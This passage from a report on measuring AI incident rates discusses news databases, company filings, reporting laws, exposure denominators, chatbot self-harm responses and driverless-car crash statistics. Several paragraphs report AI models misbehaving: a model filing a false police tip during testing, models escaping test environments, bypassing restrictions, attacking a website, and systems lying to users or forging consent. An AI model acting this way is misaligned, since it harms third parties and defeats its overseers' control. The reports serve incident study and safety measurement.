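A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the AIID labels were nearly useless for predicting the DMV labels. The monthly incident counts were also only weakly correlated, at 0.123. Allowing for late news reports raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant. (Abraham and colleagues' dates, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74 months, so either the dates or their count of months is wrong.)

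Much of the disagreement arises because 46 of the 85 months were labeled "no incidents" in the AIID, a label the DMV data never received. The labels matched in 13 of the other 39 months, slightly more than the eight or so expected by chance, but this agreement is too weak to base a policy on.

The test is somewhat unfair to the AIID. The DMV receives reports of collisions that no newspaper would cover, whereas the AIID's list included cars outside California and Teslas with a human supervising. Splitting a handful of incidents into six phases month by month also produces a lot of noise. The databases might agree better on a simpler question, such as whether risk fell over five years. But journalists follow driverless cars closely, so the news is probably an even worse guide to most other AI harms.

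Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know the industry can learn more from the same records. By reading the AIID's reports, they identified Waymo's first Californian incident in 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's exit after an incident in October 2023. These events pointed to two of the most important turning points in the DMV data. But the researchers had already analysed that data, so a panel that had never seen it would be a better test.

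They also examined 296 deepfake incidents, for which no compulsory record exists. They measured exposure by the popularity of eight programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. The analysis found a lasting increase in risk from March 2022, and the finding held under many changes to the statistical settings. The method is therefore stable, but that doesn't establish that the AIID follows the real number of deepfake scams.

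### What companies disclose

Companies see failures that never reach the news, so their disclosures might fill some of the gaps. Firms registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe in their filings any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether AI incidents appear in these filings. They gathered 9,001 incidents from three databases and sorted them into types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. For 1,901 of the incidents, they could check what a company involved had filed before and after the incident.

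For half of those 1,901 incidents, the company did not mention that type of risk in its filings, either before or after. Coverage was much better when the company stood to lose money. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for instance, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned investors about the kind of risk behind the chatbot's message but not the kind behind the lost traffic.

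The standard for coverage is also loose, because a general warning that AI may make errors is enough. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Private companies are missing, although the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

The share of incidents whose risk type the filings never mentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This seems to be mainly because companies added AI to their lists of risks after the release of ChatGPT. An analyst who treated the filings as a record of incidents would mistake the new wording for a large increase in incidents.

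Sometimes only the developer can tell that AI was involved. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic was running a test on 18 July 2026 in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the police tip form, posing as a possible witness. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things or entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

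Anthropic disclosed the false tip on 9 October, along with cases in which Claude models had exploited flaws in outside servers or worked around restrictions to reach paid data. It also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Police called the company's two-month delay in reporting the incident "unacceptable" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026).

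The police had received the tip, but it had gone to spam, and they could not have known that a language model wrote it. If Anthropic had not looked for such cases and published what it found, the incident would probably not be in any database. Because the disclosure came late, anyone who counted July's incidents in September would have missed this one. Many reports arrive late, so the most recent months tend to look safer than they were.

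Outsiders could not have done Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts. The company found four models that had reached the open internet during tests because of a configuration error, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One model uploaded a malicious software package, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

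Mills (2026) reports a far larger number in *Scoop*, an Axios article of 26 September. Unnamed sources told her that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, many of them not public, in which models had taken problematic steps such as bypassing safeguards or escaping from test environments. That would be more than ten times the number of incidents in the AIID, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the episodes include failed attempts and tests in which researchers were trying to make the model misbehave. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm, so many would be neither incidents nor near misses as defined here.

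The companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a small percentage of them is a large number. Even so, if 1% of 20,000 episodes had harmed someone outside the company, that would add 200 incidents, an eighth of the AIID's total. Without a published breakdown, outsiders can't tell whether the true figure is closer to 1% or to zero.

Independent evaluators can see evidence that the public can't, but they can't always publish it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the redactions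 in general terms, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

The evidence concerned the speed of research, not incidents, and Anthropic's reason might not apply to incident data. Not all of METR's reviews involve such heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where noted in the text.

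Access to internal information can change an evaluator's conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

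### What the reporting laws require

Several laws now oblige developers to report some incidents, but mostly to officials.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Developers of the models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | In force |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Developers and users of AI in sensitive areas such as hiring or credit | Serious incidents, to national authorities | Main high-risk rules postponed |
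| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, to a state office | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Similar events, to the state | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Those for high-risk systems were due a year later, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to delay the main ones until at least December 2027. The EU definition of a serious incident is also narrow, and Mengesha and colleagues complain that it excludes many harms ordinary readers would call serious.

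SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. RAISE will set a deadline of 72 hours. The false police tip would probably not have qualified under SB 53, because nobody was hurt.

The public will see little of what companies report. The EU act does not require officials to combine or publish the reports, and neither the California nor the New York law requires companies to disclose individual incidents publicly. From January 2027, California's office must give the governor and legislature an anonymized annual summary. These summaries could show whether reports are becoming more common, but they will cover few companies and only very serious events, so the numbers may be too small to reveal a trend. Mengesha and colleagues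 found no AI-specific reporting requirement outside the EU, California and New York as of May 2026.

### Ways to correct the record

Compulsory reporting works best when companies can detect the incidents, the penalties for not reporting outweigh the embarrassment of reporting, and the legal definition stays the same. California's rules for driverless cars come fairly close to meeting these conditions. A new reporting law makes incident counts from before and after it hard to compare. If a government had introduced one in the second year of the example above, recorded incidents would have jumped even as the system became safer. Analysts should start a new series once companies have got used to the rules and keep it separate from the old one.

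An easier remedy is to keep the method fixed. Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing two periods with the same definitions, sources and procedure, because a constant bias then cancels out. If the reporting fraction in the example had stayed at 1%, the record would have shown 10 incidents and then 20. The recorded rate would have halved along with the true one, and the analyst would not have needed to know the fraction.

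However, researchers who keep their method constant control only capture and scope. They can't stop newspapers from becoming more interested in AI, or companies from becoming more secretive. Atherton and McGregor also warn that editors sometimes merge or relabel the companies and systems named in old records, which changes the totals without any new event, so researchers also need to save a copy of the database.

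Researchers can estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing overlapping sources, a method epidemiologists call capture-recapture. Suppose they find 100 incidents in company logs and 80 in insurance claims, with 20 on both lists. The logs then contain a quarter of the incidents in the claims. If the lists are independent, the logs should also contain about a quarter of all incidents, which puts the true total near 400.

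The AIID and the OECD monitor are a poor pair for this purpose because both rely on the news and probably share many sources. If shared sources had put 60 incidents on both lists, the estimate would have fallen to 133. The method also leaves out incidents that could never appear on either list, such as unfair credit scores that nobody noticed.

An audit does not depend on publicity because it uses the system's own logs. An auditor draws a random sample of uses, counts the incidents and compares the result with the public record. Because harm is rare, the sample must be large. At 50 incidents per million uses, a sample of 10,000 would most likely contain none, while two million would contain about 100. Software would have to do most of the reading, so the auditor must also find out how many incidents the software misses. Some harm leaves no trace in the logs because it happens later and elsewhere.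 The auditor also needs permission to publish the result, and METR's experience shows that this permission is not automatic.

When an analyst can't correct for changes in reporting, they can still calculate how large a change would reverse the conclusion. In the example, the recorded rate rose by 50%, so the true rate could have fallen only if the fraction of incidents reported grew by more than 50%. Readers can then judge whether that much growth is plausible, perhaps by checking how much news coverage of AI grew over the same period.

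### Choosing a source for each measurement

The best sources for the incident rate are compulsory reports and audited company logs, as long as they come with figures on how much the systems are used. Databases built from news reports are a bad source for it. Atherton and McGregor themselves warn against using counts from the AI Incident Database to compare safety rates without a sound measure of exposure and an account of what the database misses.

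The AIID is more helpful for studying recurrence. If a developer says it has fixed a failure and a newspaper documents the same failure six months later, one good report is enough to show that it recurred, even if many others are missing. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that a failure has not recurred, so showing that requires company logs or repeated tests. Researchers also have to define the failure type themselves. The AIID links "variants", but these normally involve the same AI system, which could exclude a failure that returns in the developer's next model. A product may also keep its name for years while the technology behind it changes completely.

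These records are little use for measuring attack cost, because attackers don't publish what they spent and failed attacks usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that they could not classify the trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Researchers have to measure attack cost in controlled tests, where they know how long the attackers worked and how often they failed.

News databases capture tail severity better than they capture ordinary incidents, because journalists rarely ignore a death or a huge loss that clearly involves AI. They may still miss severe harm that is spread thinly over many people or that a company doesn't disclose. The American laws target some of the worst events, but until officials publish more than summaries, outside researchers will have to rely on cases that became news.

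## Measuring incidents per unit of use

Calculating an incident rate takes a single division, but two analysts can reach opposite conclusions from the same incidents if they divide by different things. A sound measurement has five steps:

1. Define the harm so narrowly that two people would count the same cases.
2. Choose the exposure, meaning the uses in which that harm could have happened.
3. Estimate both for two periods, using the same method each time.
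4. Divide, and compare the two rates.
5. State how large the error could be.

The order matters, because an analyst who picks the exposure last has the same freedom that Duffey had with his units of experience.

### Stating the question

For the first two steps, Mengesha and colleagues recommend a question with four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. They call the format SORT and based it on a template that doctors use to frame clinical questions.

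For the shop whose AI agent handles refunds, a SORT question would be "Among refund requests (subject) that the agent settles without a clerk's approval (opportunity), how many end with money going to the wrong person (risk event) per year (timeframe)?" This wording establishes in advance that requests a clerk checked don't count as exposure, and that a payment to the wrong person counts as harm even if the shop later recovers it.

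The analyst then needs a number for the harm and another for the exposure. The best evidence is a direct record, such as the crash reports that driverless car companies must file. If there is no direct record, the analyst combines partial sources or, if that fails, asks experts for a plausible range. If the top of the range is more than 100 times the bottom, Mengesha and colleagues think the analyst should decline to answer. They could not give a trend for wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition, because nobody keeps an inventory of the searches that state and local police run. The closest official figure, about 60,000 searches, covers seven federal agencies over several years.

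The last step is to name the trend. Mengesha and colleagues call it "mitigating" if use is growing and the rate is falling, and "escalating" if the rate is rising and use isn't falling. Two other labels cover shrinking use. Supporters of the learning curve should expect mitigating trends. The software-like forecast predicts a flat rate, but the scheme has no label for that. It calls a trend "unclassifiable" when the two rates are within about 5% of each other, and also when the data are too poor to tell. Anyone who uses the scheme to choose between the forecasts should therefore report flat rates separately.

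### Choosing the exposure

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that answers questions and can also work alone on longer jobs. The company records 100 incidents one year and 300 the next.

| Measure of exposure | First year | Second year | Incidents per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 15 million | Up 100% |
| Agent tasks | 20 million | 50 million | Up 20% |
| Messages | 2 billion | 6 billion | No change |
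| Hours of unsupervised work | 5 million | 25 million | Down 40% |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | Down 85% |

The company could truthfully announce that its product had become 85% safer even though the danger to each user had doubled, because use grew much faster than the number of customers. The customer base grew slowly, but each customer gave the product more and longer jobs, and newer models wrote much more text to work out their answers.

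Tokens are the worst unit of use to choose. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, points out that reasoning models can use orders of magnitude more tokens for small gains in performance. A developer that switched to such a model would lower its incidents per token without preventing any harm.

Dividing incidents by the number of users is a reasonable way to estimate how likely a customer is to be harmed in a year. This resembles Barnett's deaths per boarding. But a person who uses an assistant all day has more chances of harm than someone who opens it once a month, so the rate per user can rise just because people use the product more.

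For agents, it matters a great deal whether incidents are counted per task or per hour. Suppose an agent makes one harmful mistake per 1,000 hours of work. If its tasks grow from 15 minutes to two hours, its rate goes from one mistake in 4,000 tasks to one in 500, which is eight times worse, although the agent is as careful as before. This is a realistic problem because, as Trout and colleagues note, the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months. Rates per hour can also mislead, since a faster agent does more in an hour and has more opportunities to do damage. The best compromise is probably to compare tasks of the same kind and length in both years, and to publish the rate per hour as a check.

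The choice of denominator also matters in medicine. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes three options for AI in hospitals: every output of a model, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, or every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs that nobody looks at. If the hospital installed another program that scored patients in the background, harm per output would fall without any patient being safer.

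Santoro doesn't clearly prefer any of the three units, but AI-assisted decisions seem the best because the AI can influence care at that point. Hospitals could also log these decisions, though most health record systems don't yet do so. Even a perfect count would not show that the AI caused the bad outcomes, because that requires a comparison with patients treated without it.

### Chatbots and self-harm

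Mengesha and colleagues' fullest example concerns conversations in which American users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked how often a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in these conversations in 2024 and 2025. They were right to divide by only these conversations. If they had divided by all conversations, millions of new users asking for recipes would have made chatbots look safer for people in distress.

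The news databases held only a handful of individual cases, so Mengesha and colleagues built their estimates from other sources, in three stages.

The estimate of weekly American chatbot users starts with ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. These figures were scaled up to all chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, and then down to the United States, which has about 18% of ChatGPT's users. The result was about 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

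Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of relevant conversations using a figure that OpenAI published in October 2025. In a given week, around 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They applied this percentage to every chatbot and every week of both years.

They used OpenAI's grading of its own models to estimate the share of ChatGPT's responses that were bad. Their estimates were 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update.

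| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | Tripled |
| Conversations with bad responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | Up by a factor of 1.7 |
| Bad responses per relevant conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | Down 44% |

The number of bad responses rose while the rate fell, so Mengesha and colleagues classified the trend as mitigating.

The whole fall in the rate comes from OpenAI's grades. The number of bad responses is the number of conversations multiplied by OpenAI's percentages, so errors in the number of users largely cancel out in the rate. If there were twice as many American users in both years, the rates would still be 0.60 and 0.33. The grades came from conversations that OpenAI described as challenging, so the true share of bad responses in ordinary conversations was probably lower in both years. OpenAI also gave no figures for models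 older than GPT-4o, and the 60% for early 2024 is an assumption.

Other companies' chatbots may not have improved at the same pace, and by May 2026 Google had not published comparable data for Gemini. Other chatbots' combined share of use grew over the two years as ChatGPT's fell from around 80% to around 60%. ChatGPT still had a little over 60% of use in late 2025, so even if no other chatbot improved at all, which is a very pessimistic assumption, the overall rate would have dropped from 0.60 to about 0.43. This estimate depends on OpenAI having graded its own models fairly.

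It may not hold for teenagers, who are involved in most of the well-known cases. Many of them use platforms such as Character.AI, where chatbots play characters and tend to agree with the user. Character.AI grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing such platforms separately.

The rise in the annual total also hides a steep fall in the monthly number of bad chatbot responses by the end of 2025. The same inputs give roughly 600,000 in July and about 130,000 in December, which is about the same as in January 2024, when chatbots had a seventh as many American users. The improvement came in two steps, when OpenAI replaced or updated its model, rather than gradually with experience. That is compatible with learning, but a fair test should cover three generations, and this is only two good releases from one company.

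Mengesha and colleagues counted what chatbots wrote. Nobody knows how often a bad response led to an injury, so their counts can't show how many lives better responses saved.

The researchers assumed that each estimate of harm could be wrong by a factor of two and each estimate of exposure by a factor of 1.5. They then recalculated the trend many times with random values drawn from within those margins. They report weights of 58.6% for a mitigating trend, 31.6% for an unclassifiable one and 9.8% for an escalating one.

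With those margins, the rate fell in about 82% of the draws and rose in about 14%. Mengesha and colleagues then moved part of the weight to "unclassifiable" as a penalty for the disagreement between draws, so the 58.6% understates the probability their model gives to a decline. A decline is still not very certain, since the model's 95% range runs from an 82% fall to a 73% rise. The model also treats errors in harm and exposure as unrelated, although both estimates here came from the same user numbers. A more useful margin would have covered the possible errors in OpenAI's grades.

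### An index of incidents and usage

Trout and colleagues tried to measure the incident rate across all of the most advanced AI. They built an index of incidents and an index of usage for 2023 to 2025. For each index, they set every data series to 1 in its first year and then averaged the series.

The incident index has four parts:

- incidents in the AIID that involve generative or frontier AI
- OpenAI's reports of illegal or abusive content and its moderation decisions
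- Anthropic's banned accounts and its reports of child abuse material
- lawsuits about generative AI, of which there were 173 over the three years

The usage index combines Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed, and business spending on AI models. Spending counts double to balance the consumer measures.

Between 2023 and 2025, incidents grew by a factor of 3.77 and usage by a factor of 19.26, so incidents per unit of use fell to 19.6% of their 2023 level.

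Trout and colleagues tested whether any one source was responsible for the fall by recalculating the ratio without each series, and then without each pair of series. With one series removed, the ratio ended at between 11% and 31% of its starting level. It fell clearly in 44 of the 45 combinations. The exception left out both the AIID and the lawsuits, leaving only company disclosures as incident data, and these are very sparse for 2023.

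Leaving out some of the series can't reveal an error that most of them share. The AIID depends on journalists and volunteers, and lawsuits depend on lawyers and courts. None of these groups could have grown 19-fold in two years. If AI had failed at the same rate per use in 2025 as in 2023, failures would have risen 19-fold, but articles and lawsuits almost certainly would not have, so the measured ratio of incidents to use would have fallen anyway. For the true rate to have stayed level, the fraction of failures reported would have had to drop to about a fifth of what it was, which is a large change but not an absurd one. Trout and colleagues themselves suspect that growing underreporting is the dominant bias in the AIID.

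Their results for individual pairs of incident and usage data show how much the choice of pair matters. AIID incidents relative to business spending fell 91% in two years, or about 70% a year. OpenAI's reports and moderation decisions relative to daily ChatGPT messages fell only 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. Only this second pair takes both numbers from the same company, and it doesn't depend on newspapers. But OpenAI may have been getting better at finding abuse, in which case the true rate fell faster than 12.5%.

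Trout and colleagues call the result "directional but not definitive" because of the many caveats their report lists. Three yearly figures are too few for a statistical trend. The incident index counts harm that companies prevented along with harm that happened, although banning an account, for example, is arguably a success. Most of the usage data concern consumers, but the report is about insuring businesses that deploy agents. Those businesses also have good reasons not to disclose failures.

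The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the AI insurer that carried out the analysis. The company would benefit if businesses and other insurers saw AI risk as manageable, although the same report argues that the worst incidents are becoming more severe. The index is weak evidence that the incident rate is falling, and its 80% figure is not a usable estimate of how fast the rate is falling.

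### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the only kind of AI with a good public measure of exposure, because people agree that miles matter and some companies count them. Incidents per mile can still be miscalculated.

Mengesha and colleagues used crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. The reports included 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Miles driven grew faster, from about 57 million to about 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. They gave a 91% weight to classifying this trend as "mitigating".

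The mileage for 2025 is an extrapolation. Only Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had announced recent totals, so Mengesha and colleagues had to guess its share of the industry. Waymo had 49% of the miles by one measure and 68% of the crash reports, and they used the average. Using either share alone would put the 2025 rate at about 4.4 or 7.5, both well below 9.4.

The larger problem is with the crash reports, because the regulator changed its reporting rule in 2025. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, explains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that companies previously had to report even a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. When IIHS researchers examined 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, they judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of them to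 the police. If the new rule removed a little over half of the minor crashes from the 2025 total, it would explain the entire fall in the rate. Nobody has shown that it removed that many, but 91% confidence is too high when the reporting rule changed between the periods being compared.

One solution is to count only crashes that were reportable under both rules, such as those that injure someone or set off an airbag. Waymo publishes the rates of these crashes for its driverless cars, along with estimates for human drivers in the same places. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026.

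| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding motorways. Waymo weights these figures towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. This matters because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco on this measure and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It does not adjust the rates for serious-injury crashes or crashes in which an airbag deploys.

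The comparison can also mislead if the two rates count different things. In 2022, Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles and had 5.9 million police-reported crashes, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A driverless fleet's rate counts each of its own cars that crashes, so it should be compared with 3.3. A fleet with a rate of 2.5 would be about a quarter safer than the average human driver, but comparing it with 1.9 would make it seem a third more dangerous.

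Waymo's researchers developed these methods in peer-reviewed papers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, including comparisons with human drivers at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. The newest numbers come from applying the same methods to more data.

In an independent check, IIHS researchers counted 64 Waymo crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, Smart Cities Dive reports. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the company's own estimate of 82%. Waymo crashed 76% less often than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% less often in San Francisco, and 4% more often in Austin, where it had driven too little for the figure to mean much.

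IIHS could not calculate rates for any other company, because the law requires companies to report crashes but not miles. Waymo discloses its driverless mileage voluntarily. A company with a poor record would have less reason to do the same, so Waymo's results may not be typical. The results also come only from urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026).

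### Telling a trend from luck

If Waymo is following aviation's learning curve, its incidents per mile should fall as its cars drive more total miles. Its advantage over human drivers is good news for road safety, but it doesn't show whether Waymo's own rate is falling.

An older example on Waymo's website lists 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, which allows a rough comparison with later driving. By June 2026 the totals were about 80 crashes in 271.3 million miles, so about 46 crashes happened in the later 200.2 million. The rate fell from 0.48 crashes per million miles in the first period to 0.23 in the second.

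The standard way to check whether luck could produce such a difference is to treat the crashes as a Poisson process, in which events happen independently and at a constant average rate. If Waymo's crash rate never changed, the earlier period's expected share of the 80 crashes would equal its share of the miles, which is 71.1 / 271.3, or 26%. We would therefore expect about 21 crashes in that period, but there were 34. Luck alone would produce a total that high only about once in a thousand times.

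The same data give a range for the size of the fall. With x₁ incidents in exposure E₁ and x₂ in exposure E₂, the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one is

R = (x₂ / E₂) / (x₁ / E₁)

and an approximate 95% range runs from R divided by m to R multiplied by m, where

m = e^(1.96 × √(1/x₁ + 1/x₂))

Here R is 0.48 and m is 1.56, so the later rate was probably between 31% and 75% of the earlier one. Fewer incidents would widen this range. With 3 and 4 crashes instead of 34 and 46, the later rate could have been anywhere from a tenth of the earlier rate to more than double it.

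Such a test can rule out luck but not a change in how crashes are counted, and Waymo's intermediate results suggest that the counting may have changed. At about 170 million miles, Waymo reported 83% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers, and the reduction has been 82% in the two updates since. Given a human rate of about 1.6 crashes per million miles, Waymo must have had roughly 47 by the 170-million-mile mark. That leaves about 13 crashes in the 99 million miles after the older count and about 33 in the latest 101 million, so the rate would have dropped by almost three-quarters and then more than doubled.

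It is hard to believe that the cars' driving changed so much in both directions, and a difference in the counting rules seems more likely. Waymo's current rules exclude crashes in which nothing touched its car, and the older count may have included them. The mix of cities has also changed, although the human rate for that mix has barely moved. In the power law, b is about 0.64 for the whole record, which would be a respectable rate of learning in industrial testing, but about 1.1 since the 170-million-mile mark. Waymo's published percentages therefore don't show whether its cars are still improving. Because the company also releases a list of individual crashes, outside researchers could recount all the years under one set of rules.

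The assumption that incidents are independent is doubtful for AI in general, because every copy of a model has the same fault. A single faulty update can cause a hundred incidents in an afternoon, and an analyst who treats them as separate events will be far too confident in the result. Grouping incidents with a common cause before running the test is a simple safeguard.

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo has only just driven enough miles to start estimating how often they happen. If a fleet drives M miles without a fatal crash, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/M per mile, at 95% confidence. Suppose human drivers on the same streets have one fatal crash every 100 million miles, which is roughly right. A driverless fleet would then need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it was safer, or about 475 million miles with one.

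Those distances are enough only if the cars are much safer than people. If they were half as deadly, a company would need around 2 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving it. Serious injuries are easier to judge. At the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, a fleet with none would need only 14 million miles to show it was safer. Waymo has had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and that difference is far too large to be luck. But its public totals combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show whether its cars cause fewer deaths.

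### A count without exposure

The Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute, collects reports of AI systems that ignore instructions, lie to users or evade their control. It recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double June's total, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn of growing risks* (2026). The total for the year had passed 1,600 by late August. In some cases, an AI system allegedly imitated its user's writing style to give itself permission to act.

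Chance is unlikely to explain the jump. If nothing had changed, two months with about 450 reports between them would rarely split more unevenly than 250 to 200. But the observatory finds its incidents in public posts on X and has no count of the tasks AI agents carried out in either month.

Growth in use would account for some of the increase. Usage in Trout and colleagues' index grew by about 350% a year, or about 13% a month. At that pace, July's count would have been around 170. For use alone to explain the jump, people would have had to give agents almost twice as much work in July as in June. That could happen after a popular product launch, but the count would look the same if agents had misbehaved more often, or if a few viral posts had encouraged other users to share their own stories.

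Most of the recorded cases did no significant harm, so many of them are near misses at most. The observatory's researchers say a growing proportion involve more serious deception. Measuring that proportion doesn't require knowing how much agents are used, but it depends on what people choose to post, and users are more likely to write about an agent that forged their consent than about one that skipped a step. The observatory wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents. If the companies also published how many tasks their agents ran each month, outsiders could turn the incident count into a rate per task.

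## Testing whether reported failures come back

An incident rate can fall because developers removed the causes of past failures, or because they blocked the specific failures people reported. Blocked failures tend to reappear in a slightly different form, so the second kind of improvement may not last.

Analysts can distinguish the two patterns by checking whether reported failures recur. Before counting, they define failure types, each a group of incidents with the same mechanism. A recurrence is a further incident of a type that somebody had already reported and the developer had claimed to have fixed.

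Suppose a medical chatbot recommends ten times the right dose of a drug because it misreads decimal points in a table. If its developer blocked all questions about that drug, the complaints would stop, but the chatbot would soon make the same mistake with another drug. If the developer instead taught the model to read decimal points, the mistakes would also stop for drugs nobody had asked about yet. Following aviation's learning curve depends on repairs like this that remove the cause, whereas on a path like software's, developers mostly patch individual failures.

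### Three levels of sameness

The answer depends on how similar two failures must be to count as the same one. There are three useful levels:

- Same input: the exact request or situation that failed before fails again.
- Same mechanism: a different input fails for the same reason.
- Same broad class: the system does the same sort of harm, for whatever reason.

A dispute in a Delaware court, described in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), illustrates the difference. Lawyers revised a brief with an AI tool and filed it without checking it. When their opponents complained about made-up quotations, the lawyers filed a corrected version the next day. They had deleted the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what earlier cases had decided. The correction removed the exact failure, fake quotations, but not the broad class, false statements about the law.

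The best test of a repair is whether the same mechanism causes another failure. Almost every fix passes if analysts check only the original input, because the developer can test that input before announcing the repair. If they check a broad enough class of failures, almost no fix will pass, since any widely used chatbot will say something harmful again. Analysts should also report whether failures in the class recur, because new mechanisms can replace the old one and leave people no safer.

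### Comparing before and after

The test has four steps:

1. Write down the failure type at all three levels, with examples of what counts and what doesn't.
2. Record when somebody first reported the failure and when the developer says the fix reached users.
3. Compare incidents per unit of use before the report and after the fix, leaving out the period in between.
4. Note how much use passed before the first recurrence.

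Suppose the shop from the first section finds that its refund agent sometimes pays a customer twice. This happens when someone asks for the same refund by email and by chat, because the agent doesn't check whether it has already paid for that order. The developer adds a filter that rejects identically worded messages, then declares the problem fixed. The shop handled 400,000 requests before the first report and has handled 600,000 since the filter went live.

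| What counts as the same failure | Before | After | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same input: identically worded messages lead to a double payment | 12 | 0 | Down 100% |
| Same mechanism: any two messages about one order lead to a double payment | 24 | 9 | Down 75% |
| Same broad class: the agent pays out money wrongly for any reason | 40 | 57 | Down 5% |

All three results are correct. The developer will want to advertise the first, although customers who worded their two messages differently still got paid twice. Using the formula from the last section, the mechanism-level fall was probably between 46% and 88%, so the filter clearly did some good. The change in the broad class could be anywhere between a 37% fall and a 42% rise. Other wrong payments rose from 16 to 48, and their rate doubled, cancelling most of the gain. This pattern matches the software-like forecast.

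The time to the first recurrence gives an early indication of whether a fix worked, before there are enough incidents to compare rates. If the fix did nothing, the old rate λ still applies, and the chance of no recurrence over an amount of use E is e^(−λE). The old rate was 6 double payments per 100,000 requests. If the first new one came after 10,000 requests, the fix might have been useless, because a useless fix would still give a 55% chance of going that long without one. If it came after 80,000, that chance is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, about three times the usual interval between failures, here 50,000 requests, has to pass without a recurrence before that is good evidence that the fix had an effect.

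### What airlines and programmers managed

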